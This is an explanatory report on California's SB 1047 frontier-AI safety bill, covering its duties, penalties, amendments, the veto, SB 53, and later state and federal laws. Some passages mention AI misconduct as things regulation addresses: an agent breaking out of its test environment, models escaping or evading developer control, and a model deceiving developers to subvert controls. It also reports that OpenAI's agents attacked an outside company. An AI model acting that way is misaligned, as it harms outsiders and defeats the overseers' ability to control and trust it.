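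Like the definition of "baseline risk" in Romney's bill, SB 1047 would not have let a developer point to a rival's covered model as the other source. But it separately excluded harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing its model. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. A developer might have argued that the attacker would have used the rival's model, so the rule against citing other covered models was less strict than it looked.

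Another exclusion applies when someone combines a model with other software and the model does not materially contribute to that software's ability to do harm.

### Duties before training

The bill required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to have reasonable protection against theft, misuse and unsafe changes to the model, including by highly skilled and well-resourced adversaries such as foreign intelligence services.

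The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on the model. The duty did not cover copies on other people's computers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis of the June version, assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch that users couldn't remove.

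The most important requirement was a written safety and security protocol. The developer had to follow it and make senior staff responsible for compliance. Its contents had to include:

- protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked as planned;
- requirements specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them;
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
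- a detailed account of how the tests dealt with later changes to the model;
- a similar account of how they dealt with the possibility that someone could use the model to create another dangerous one;
- the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol.

The bill's term for later changes to a model is "post-training modification", which includes fine-tuning the model, giving it access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. A developer that tested only the finished product, with its safeguards in place, would not have complied.

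The bill did not require specific tests or set a passing score. Developers could choose their own methods, and no official had to approve the protocol. But they had to publish it and send a copy to the attorney general, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full text. Winston & Strawn warned that heavy use of the exception for confidential information could weaken the disclosure requirement.

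The developer had to publish the protocol before training a covered model, so the public would have learned in advance that the model was planned. The developer then had to review the protocol every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

### Duties before use or release

A second group of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. Unlike Romney's bill, SB 1047 would therefore have covered most internal use of an unreleased model.

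By that point the developer had to:

1. assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
2. record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and keep the records until five years after the model was no longer available;
3. take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
4. take reasonable care to make the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, traceable to the model.

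The bill then prohibited using or releasing the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

A dangerous ability alone would not have made releasing a model unlawful. If a model could produce instructions for making a pathogen but its safeguards reliably kept people from getting them, the remaining risk might have been reasonable. The bill sets no numerical threshold for reasonable risk. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives developers little guidance.

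#### Judging reasonable care

To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could have followed its own protocol exactly and still lost in court. SB 1047 did not offer developers the presumption in their favor that Colorado's 2024 act did. Unlike Hawaii's SB 2572, however, it would not have required a developer to prove its model safe, because in a civil case the attorney general would normally have had to prove the violation.

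The ban on unreasonable risk doesn't contain the words "reasonable care". Under a strict reading, a developer that tested its model thoroughly but missed a serious danger could have broken the law by releasing it. Mowshowitz assumed that a developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. A court would probably have agreed, since it is hard to call a risk unreasonable if no careful developer could have found it.

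The attorney general would not have seen the test results before release unless the developer volunteered them. The first report was due within 30 days after release. The bill gave the attorney general an express right to the full protocol and full audit report, but not to the underlying test records.

### Duties after release

Each year the developer had to re-evaluate its safeguards and send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's use or release. Each statement had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the result of the developer's assessment, and how the signer had verified compliance. It also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm, which a company could not do just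 by listing the procedures it had followed.

From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly audit by an independent auditor with access to unredacted material. The auditor would have reported any failures to comply and assessed the developer's internal controls, and the developer would have published the report with permitted redactions. State regulations for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027, so auditors might have done the first audits with only the bill's general instruction to follow best practices.

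Safety incidents had a much shorter deadline. The developer had to report one to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. Four kinds of event could qualify:

- the model autonomously did something other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked or maliciously used the weights, or the weights escaped;
- an important technical or administrative control failed;
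- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

A company would have had to report an event only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so a chatbot ignoring a formatting instruction would not have required a report. The reporting duty did not depend on release, so an agent breaking out of its test environment might have required a report even if the company had never released the agent.

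### Computing clusters and whistleblowers

The bill also regulated companies that rent out computing power. These rules applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It also had to keep the IP addresses the customer used and be able to shut down the customer's training or models promptly. The bill didn't specify when the operator would have had to shut them down.

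Unlike the cloud rules in Romney's bill, these checks had a minimum size and applied to American and foreign customers alike.

Developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be a covered model. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The bill did not protect employees who went to the press, though other laws might have.

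Developers also had to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who had raised the concern. At least once a quarter, they had to share the reports with officers and directors who were not involved in the allegations.

### The Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two further members. No member, including the one from the AI industry, could have had a financial interest in a company the board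 regulated, such as shares in a frontier developer.

The board could approve or reject what the Government Operations Agency wrote. The bill required the agency to issue regulations on the compute thresholds and on audits, and guidance on preventing critical harms, by 2027 and every year after. The audit rules would have been binding, but developers only had to "consider" the guidance, along with advice from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. Ignoring good advice would still have made it harder for them to show reasonable care. Neither the board nor the agency could license a model or block its release.

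SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, preferably based at the University of California. A 14-member consortium would have planned the cluster and reported to the legislature by 1 January 2026. The bill did not pay for the cluster, and even the planning would have started only if legislators put money for it in a state budget.

### Enforcement

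Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue over violations, except that employees could ask a court to stop retaliation. The bill created no new crimes. The table shows the maximum civil penalties.

| Who broke the act | First violation | Later violations | Harm or imminent threat required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, for breach of its safety duties | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model | 30% of that cost | Yes |
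| Developer, for retaliation against a whistleblower | The penalty in the state Labor Code | The same | No |
| Operator of a computing cluster, or an auditor | $50,000 | $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations | No |

The harm in the first row could be any death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, not only a critical harm. A violation that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety also qualified. If a developer neglected its security and thieves used the stolen model to rob one small business, the attorney general could have sought a penalty. Mowshowitz's short summary, which ties fines to critical harms, is therefore narrower than the bill's text. The penalties applied only to violations from 2026 onwards.

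A developer that never wrote a protocol could not have been liable for this penalty unless the failure caused harm or created an imminent threat. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply or to stop using the model. But according to Calvin, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would have needed a strong case.

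The attorney general could also have sought legal costs and damages, including punitive damages. These awards could have been far larger than the civil penalty. The bill would have left other laws in place, so injured people could still have sued for ordinary negligence. If a company had structured itself to unreasonably avoid liability, a court could have made its affiliates pay too.

The provision on penalties for auditors contains a mistake. It covers auditors who violate a paragraph on publishing the audit report, but that paragraph gives the duty to publish to the developer. An auditor who knowingly lied would still have faced a penalty under wording later in the same provision.

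### An example: removing the safeguards from an open-weight model

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. The model is covered, so the maximum civil penalties are:

- first violation: 10% × $150 million = $15 million
- later violation: 30% × $150 million = $45 million

If someone downloaded a developer's model and spent $1 million on fine-tuning that removed its safeguards, an attacker might then use the altered copy to do $600 million of damage to California's water systems. The person who removed the safeguards would have spent too little to count as a developer and would have no duties under SB 1047, though other laws might apply. Any case the attorney general brought under the bill would therefore be against the original developer.

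The first difficulty is whether the altered copy is still a "covered model derivative". The official text lists four kinds:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
3. a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
4. a copy combined with other software.

Under a literal reading, the altered copy does not count as a derivative. It isn't an unmodified copy, the change involved fine-tuning, and $1 million is less than the $10 million in the third item. The wording produces odd results. A copy fine-tuned for $12 million could have been a derivative. The altered copy would also have counted if the person had removed the safeguards without fine-tuning, for example by deleting a separate filter that blocked dangerous answers, because the second item has no minimum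 cost.

The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this. In the June version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, the third item had no minimum cost, so a $1 million alteration counted as a derivative. Wiener added the $10 million figure in August to free people who did less fine-tuning from developers' duties, as Calvin explains, and someone seems to have copied it into the definition of a derivative too. Mowshowitz thought the original developer was responsible for cheap alterations. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced the $10 million condition without commenting on its effect.

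The attorney general could have asked a court to follow the apparent intention, because the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The attorney general could also have relied on the fourth item, since anyone who runs a model combines it with other software. That argument is weaker, because it would make almost every altered copy a derivative, and the conditions in the third item would then have no effect.

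Even if the copy was not a derivative, the developer could still have been liable. The definition of critical harm included harm that the covered model itself materially enabled, and the attacker's copy came from the published original. The developer's protocol also had to explain how it tested for post-training modifications, however little they cost. A developer that had never checked whether cheap fine-tuning would remove the safeguards would have broken that duty whether or not the copy was a derivative.

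The attorney general would still have had to prove that a violation caused the damage. The developer could have argued that it had tested for this kind of alteration and taken reasonable care, or that the attacker could have done the same damage without its model. The bill would have voided any licence terms that shifted the developer's liability to people who downloaded the weights. If the developer had lost, the $15 million limit would have applied only to the civil penalty, and the court could also have awarded damages for the $600 million loss.

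If nobody had yet used an altered copy of a developer's model, the attorney general could have sought a penalty only by showing that the developer's violation posed an imminent threat. A court might have ordered the developer to stop distributing the model's weights, but that would not have removed the copies already downloaded.

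## How SB 1047 was amended, passed, vetoed and replaced

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and changed it repeatedly over the next six months, often to meet objections from AI companies and open-source developers. By the time it reached Governor Newsom, the bill no longer created a state division to oversee developers, required sworn certificates, or imposed fines for breaches that harmed nobody. Newsom still vetoed it, but a year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener that kept many of its ideas. New York and Illinois passed their own laws.

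### The version of March 2024

The March version dealt with "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to enable one of the catastrophes listed in the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after other people had modified it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) describes how this would have worked:

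1. A developer that made the determination certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division. It then avoided most of the other duties.
2. A developer that couldn't make it had to secure the model, build a way to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol before training.
3. After training, the developer tested the model and considered the question again.
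4. If the answer was still no, the developer could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

A coalition of trade groups called this a catch-22, because a developer would have to vouch for a model's safety before training it but could learn whether it was safe only by training it. The committee's analysts replied, correctly, that the bill required a developer only to determine *whether* it could vouch for the model, and allowed training either way. But they also expected that most developers could not make this determination before training, so the first step would have achieved little.

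The coalition had a stronger argument against the duty to follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and standards from bodies the bill didn't name. The analysts conceded that this language was arguably too vague.

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted it stricter. It asked Wiener to remove the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, since nobody could estimate such a figure in a test. It also wanted the state or independent auditors to check developers' work. Wiener kept the $500 million figure, but a June amendment made audits compulsory.

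### The Assembly's changes in June

After the Senate passed the bill, the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by the Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, rewrote much of it. By then the bill covered only models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, and no longer covered cheaper models with similar benchmark scores. An intermediate text on LegiPlex shows that the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption".

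The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) accepted the industry trade groups' complaint that developers couldn't judge a model that didn't yet exist. But it responded by removing the exemption, which broadened the bill by requiring every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks.

The committee also closed several loopholes:

- A developer could have copied its finished model to other computers and claimed that the copy was an exempt "derivative".
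- A company that trained models on its own computing cluster might not have counted as a developer.
- The bill told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which the committee feared might only mean trying not to. It substituted a clear prohibition.
- The bill counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The maker of a robot that stabbed people might have escaped the law by pointing out that anyone can pick up a knife. The committee replaced this test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

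Open-source developers got one important concession. The committee limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled.

The committee was less sure what to do about fine-tuning. The original developer would have stayed responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. Yet far less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and estimated from OpenAI's guidance that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough for a noticeable change:

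(13 × 10^12) ÷ (2 × 10^5) = 6.5 × 10^7

The original training used about 65 million times as much text. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of possible changes. It left the problem to the Frontier Model Division, which could have adjusted the thresholds from 2027.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it substantially. It objected mainly that the bill would let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

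Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety plan of their own choosing. Before a catastrophe, the state could act mainly against companies that had no plan, didn't carry it out or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if defects in its plan had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that AI developers should have a duty to investigate and prevent catastrophic misuse because they can train a model to refuse, whereas laptop makers can't realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop.

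This would have let companies experiment, but it relied heavily on the threat of liability, which is weakest for the largest disasters.

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests on 15 August, when the bill left the appropriations committee. As Calvin explains, the amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also required developers to specify tests before release instead of before training, and removed a requirement for uniform, public prices that had little to do with catastrophes. The new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was close to Anthropic's request for $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

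| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same as in June |
| Exemption for models judged safe in advance | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the developer's precautions | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
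| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Independent audits | Optional | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |
| Civil penalties without harm or an imminent threat | Yes | Yes | No, for developers' safety duties |

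The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably weakened the bill but made it more predictable. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that reasonable assurance likely required more confidence in a developer's precautions, while reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. Judges would have had to work out what "reasonable assurance" meant in a case about a possible catastrophe.

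Deleting the perjury penalty took an alarming word out of the bill but had little legal effect, since other laws already covered false documents submitted to public agencies. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so the penalty would not have sent developers to jail for honest mistakes about their models' safety, despite some critics' claims.

Under the amended bill, audits would start two years earlier, but developers would no longer need a certificate before releasing a model and would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

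Wiener refused some of Anthropic's other requests. He kept the identity checks on large customers of computing clusters and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. He also kept broad protection for whistleblowers and the catch-all category in the bill's definition of critical harm. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

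In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. The company believed that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. It thought the bill had met so much opposition partly because its supporters had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

### Votes, supporters and opponents

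No Republican voted for or against the bill in the two committee votes listed below. The figures come from Open States' records for May and June, both titled *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Senate committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

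Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although Wiener had made large concessions between the votes. By then the bill was far better known, and opponents had organised against it.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Labour organisations also backed it. The best-known supporters were scientists. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it had no licensing system. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was developing frontier models, said in August that California should probably pass it.

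Most large AI companies opposed or criticized the bill. Google and Meta sent Wiener their concerns, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. A coalition that included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom also asked for a veto, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected to regulating the development of models at all, as opposed to their misuse, so no amendment could have met its objection.

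The most damaging opposition probably came from Newsom's own party. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that developers couldn't reasonably be expected to control everything users did with open-source software, as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Government Technology called their request an unusual intervention in state politics, since the legislature had not yet passed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill.

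Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again after the amendments, in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August. They thought tests for dangerous abilities were too undeveloped to support such a law. They also argued that California couldn't keep a dangerous open-weight model out of the state, because Californians could download one published elsewhere. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons, the approach Eshoo had taken in her gene synthesis bill.

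Although they opposed the bill, they supported its whistleblower rules, public reports and research on the CalCompute cluster. They had defended California's privacy laws against federal preemption, but thought the states should defer to Congress on frontier AI.

### The veto and the expert group

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

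Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought that a law for California alone "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. This left room for another bill, but his reasons would have supported several quite different ones.

Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had originally received enough votes to meet that threshold in the Senate but was six short of it in the Assembly. Legislators did not override the veto.

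Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She noted that Congress and the Biden administration were working on AI. But the bills to create a federal testing institute lapsed three months later, and Trump revoked Biden's order that month.

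Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that companies report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The group thought governments need not wait for harm before acting.

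The report also partly supported Newsom's complaint about size. It warned against relying on training compute alone but accepted compute as a useful first filter for deciding which models to regulate.

### California's SB 53

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

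SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the condition about training cost. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model above that threshold and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the successor to the safety and security protocol. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic abilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and deals with risks from using models internally. The company must also release a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model.

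SB 53 sets no standard that these plans have to meet. Its biggest omission is SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It also leaves out the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and that operators of computing clusters check their customers' identities. A developer could find that its model gives serious help with a biological weapon, publish a summary of that finding and release the model, provided its own framework allowed this.

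The law covers a "catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

#### Changes before the final vote

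The July version was stricter because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had added yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The committee had also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small start-ups.

By September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments meant to address opponents' concerns had made these changes:

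- the audits were gone;
- the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million;
- the maximum civil penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million;
- contractors had lost their whistleblower protection;
- developers would send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, instead of publishing the assessments.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, so the developer may worry more about bad publicity. But the attorney general can seek the penalty without showing harm or an imminent threat, which SB 1047's final text would have required.

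The amendments also weakened incident reporting. The July text would have required a developer to report any unauthorised access to its model weights, but the September text requires this only if the access leads to death or injury. This defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because a warning about stolen weights is most useful before anyone is hurt.

The rule on deception is better. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even when no harm follows. The rule doesn't apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 had no separate category for deception, though its broader rules on autonomous behaviour and failed controls would have covered some cases.

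#### The resemblance to Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic supported SB 53, which resembles what the company had asked for in July 2024. Developers choose the contents of their own plans, and the state mainly checks that they publish them, follow them and tell the truth. The normal deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested, but a developer has only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

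But SB 53 lacks what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, liability for a developer whose poor plan contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned in its August 2024 letter that if a law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak plans and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53 also requires companies to follow their plans, but that helps little if the plans are weak.

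Opposition was much milder than in 2024. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, but the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended it. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The text it passed would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

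Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53, though it is stricter on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, as under SB 1047, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

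Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California had dropped twice. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have started audits in 2030. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its published plan, which an outsider reading the plan usually can't. However, an audit against the company's own plan wouldn't show whether the plan is good enough.

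A developer that operates nationally may find it easiest to follow the strictest state rule on each subject everywhere. In that case, an audit requirement in Illinois could lead companies based in California to undergo audits, even though California's legislators gave up requiring them.

### Attempts at federal preemption

Companies that wanted federal rules instead of state ones have mostly gained neither a comprehensive federal law nor relief from state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Ted Cruz promoted a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Later that year Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence act and failed again.

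On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Under the order, some states could also lose broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges, Congress and how far states give way. The Justice Department's part in the case against Colorado's AI act showed that the administration was willing to go to court.

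The preemption proposals of 2026 differ mainly in whether federal law would set a maximum or a minimum for state rules. If Congress passed the Senate draft on blocking unsafe models and did not require audits, the law could cancel the Illinois audits without replacing them. The revised FRONTIER Act would set only a minimum, so a stronger state audit requirement could survive.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal reporting requirements that developers can follow instead of the state's. As of late November 2026, Congress had still not passed a general preemption law for frontier AI, and SB 53 remained in force.

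## The arguments for and against SB 1047

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 explained their positions in long letters, so their arguments are unusually easy to compare. But Wiener was still changing the bill as they wrote. Many of the best-known objections came before his amendments of 15 August 2024, and some no longer applied when the bill reached Newsom.

### The supporters' case

The argument for the bill had three premises and a conclusion:

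1. Frontier models may soon be able to cause severe harm or help people cause it.
2. The leading developers have already promised to test for such dangers and guard against them.
3. A company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes costly.
4. The law should therefore require developers of the largest models to take reasonable care.

Supporters defended the first premise mainly with expert judgment. Bengio and colleagues conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them probable enough to justify safety tests and warned that some could arrive within years. Wiener (2024), answering a letter from Zoe Lofgren, cited the risks of new pathogens and of cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat. Anthropic told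 Newsom that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years. The companies know their models better than anyone else, though they may gain when people think their products are powerful.

The promises in the second premise came from the White House commitments of July 2023 and a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to withhold any model whose severe risks they couldn't keep within limits they had set. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments" that the largest companies had already made. Employees of those companies called it "feasible and appropriate" to test the most powerful models for severe harms, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

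The claim that SB 1047 "codifies" promises companies had already made helped its supporters, because a company that has promised to run tests can't easily call them impossible or ruinous. But the word understated what the bill would have done. It would have added penalties and a yearly independent audit, neither of which was part of the promises.

On the third premise, Bengio and colleagues argued that companies had "massive incentives" to neglect precautions, and cited Boeing as a case where self-regulation had ended horribly. Anthropic added that some developers had never adopted a safety policy, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

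The scientists' letter also argued, less convincingly, that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This holds for liability, since a company whose model can't cause a catastrophe will never have to pay for one. But the protocols, records and audits would have cost the same whether or not the danger was real.

### Whether the developers kept their promises

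Events since 2024 support the third premise, though the leading developers have not abandoned testing. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections against biological misuse in 2025 before they had proof that their models needed them. OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August 2026, after its agents attacked an outside company.

But developers also rewrote or missed their own commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development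 if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The OpenAI and Anthropic revisions both made the company's precautions depend on what its rivals did. A legal duty on every large developer would reduce the pressure to relax precautions when rivals do, which is the best reason for replacing promises with law.

SB 1047 would have only partly reduced the pressure on developers to weaken their safety protocols. Developers could have changed their protocols as long as they published the changes, and courts would have compared each protocol with those of similar companies. If every company had weakened its protocol at once, that comparison would have become less demanding. A court could still have found the whole industry careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for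 not having working radios, although most tugboat companies didn't supply them.

### Speculative dangers

Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained to Wiener that the bill leaned towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. NetChoice and the co-signers of its letter pointed out that nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Fei-Fei Li (2024), whom Newsom later asked for advice on AI policy, wrote in *Fortune* that she found it most alarming that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes.

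These critics made two claims: that the evidence for catastrophic harm was missing, and that legislators should deal first with harms already happening.

Wiener had a good answer to the second objection. California's legislature usually addresses each problem in a separate bill, and it had started the session with more than 50 bills on AI. About 30 were still under consideration in August, including bills on deepfakes, deceptive election material and automated decisions. Legislators could have passed those as well as SB 1047.

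The claim about evidence was harder to answer because supporters were relying on forecasts. But when a technology is new and its abilities are growing, the absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence that none will happen. Some of the research that critics cited was also irrelevant. Lofgren and Eshoo referred to a paper questioning whether models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. If abilities grow steadily, developers can predict them better, which makes a duty to test easier to meet.

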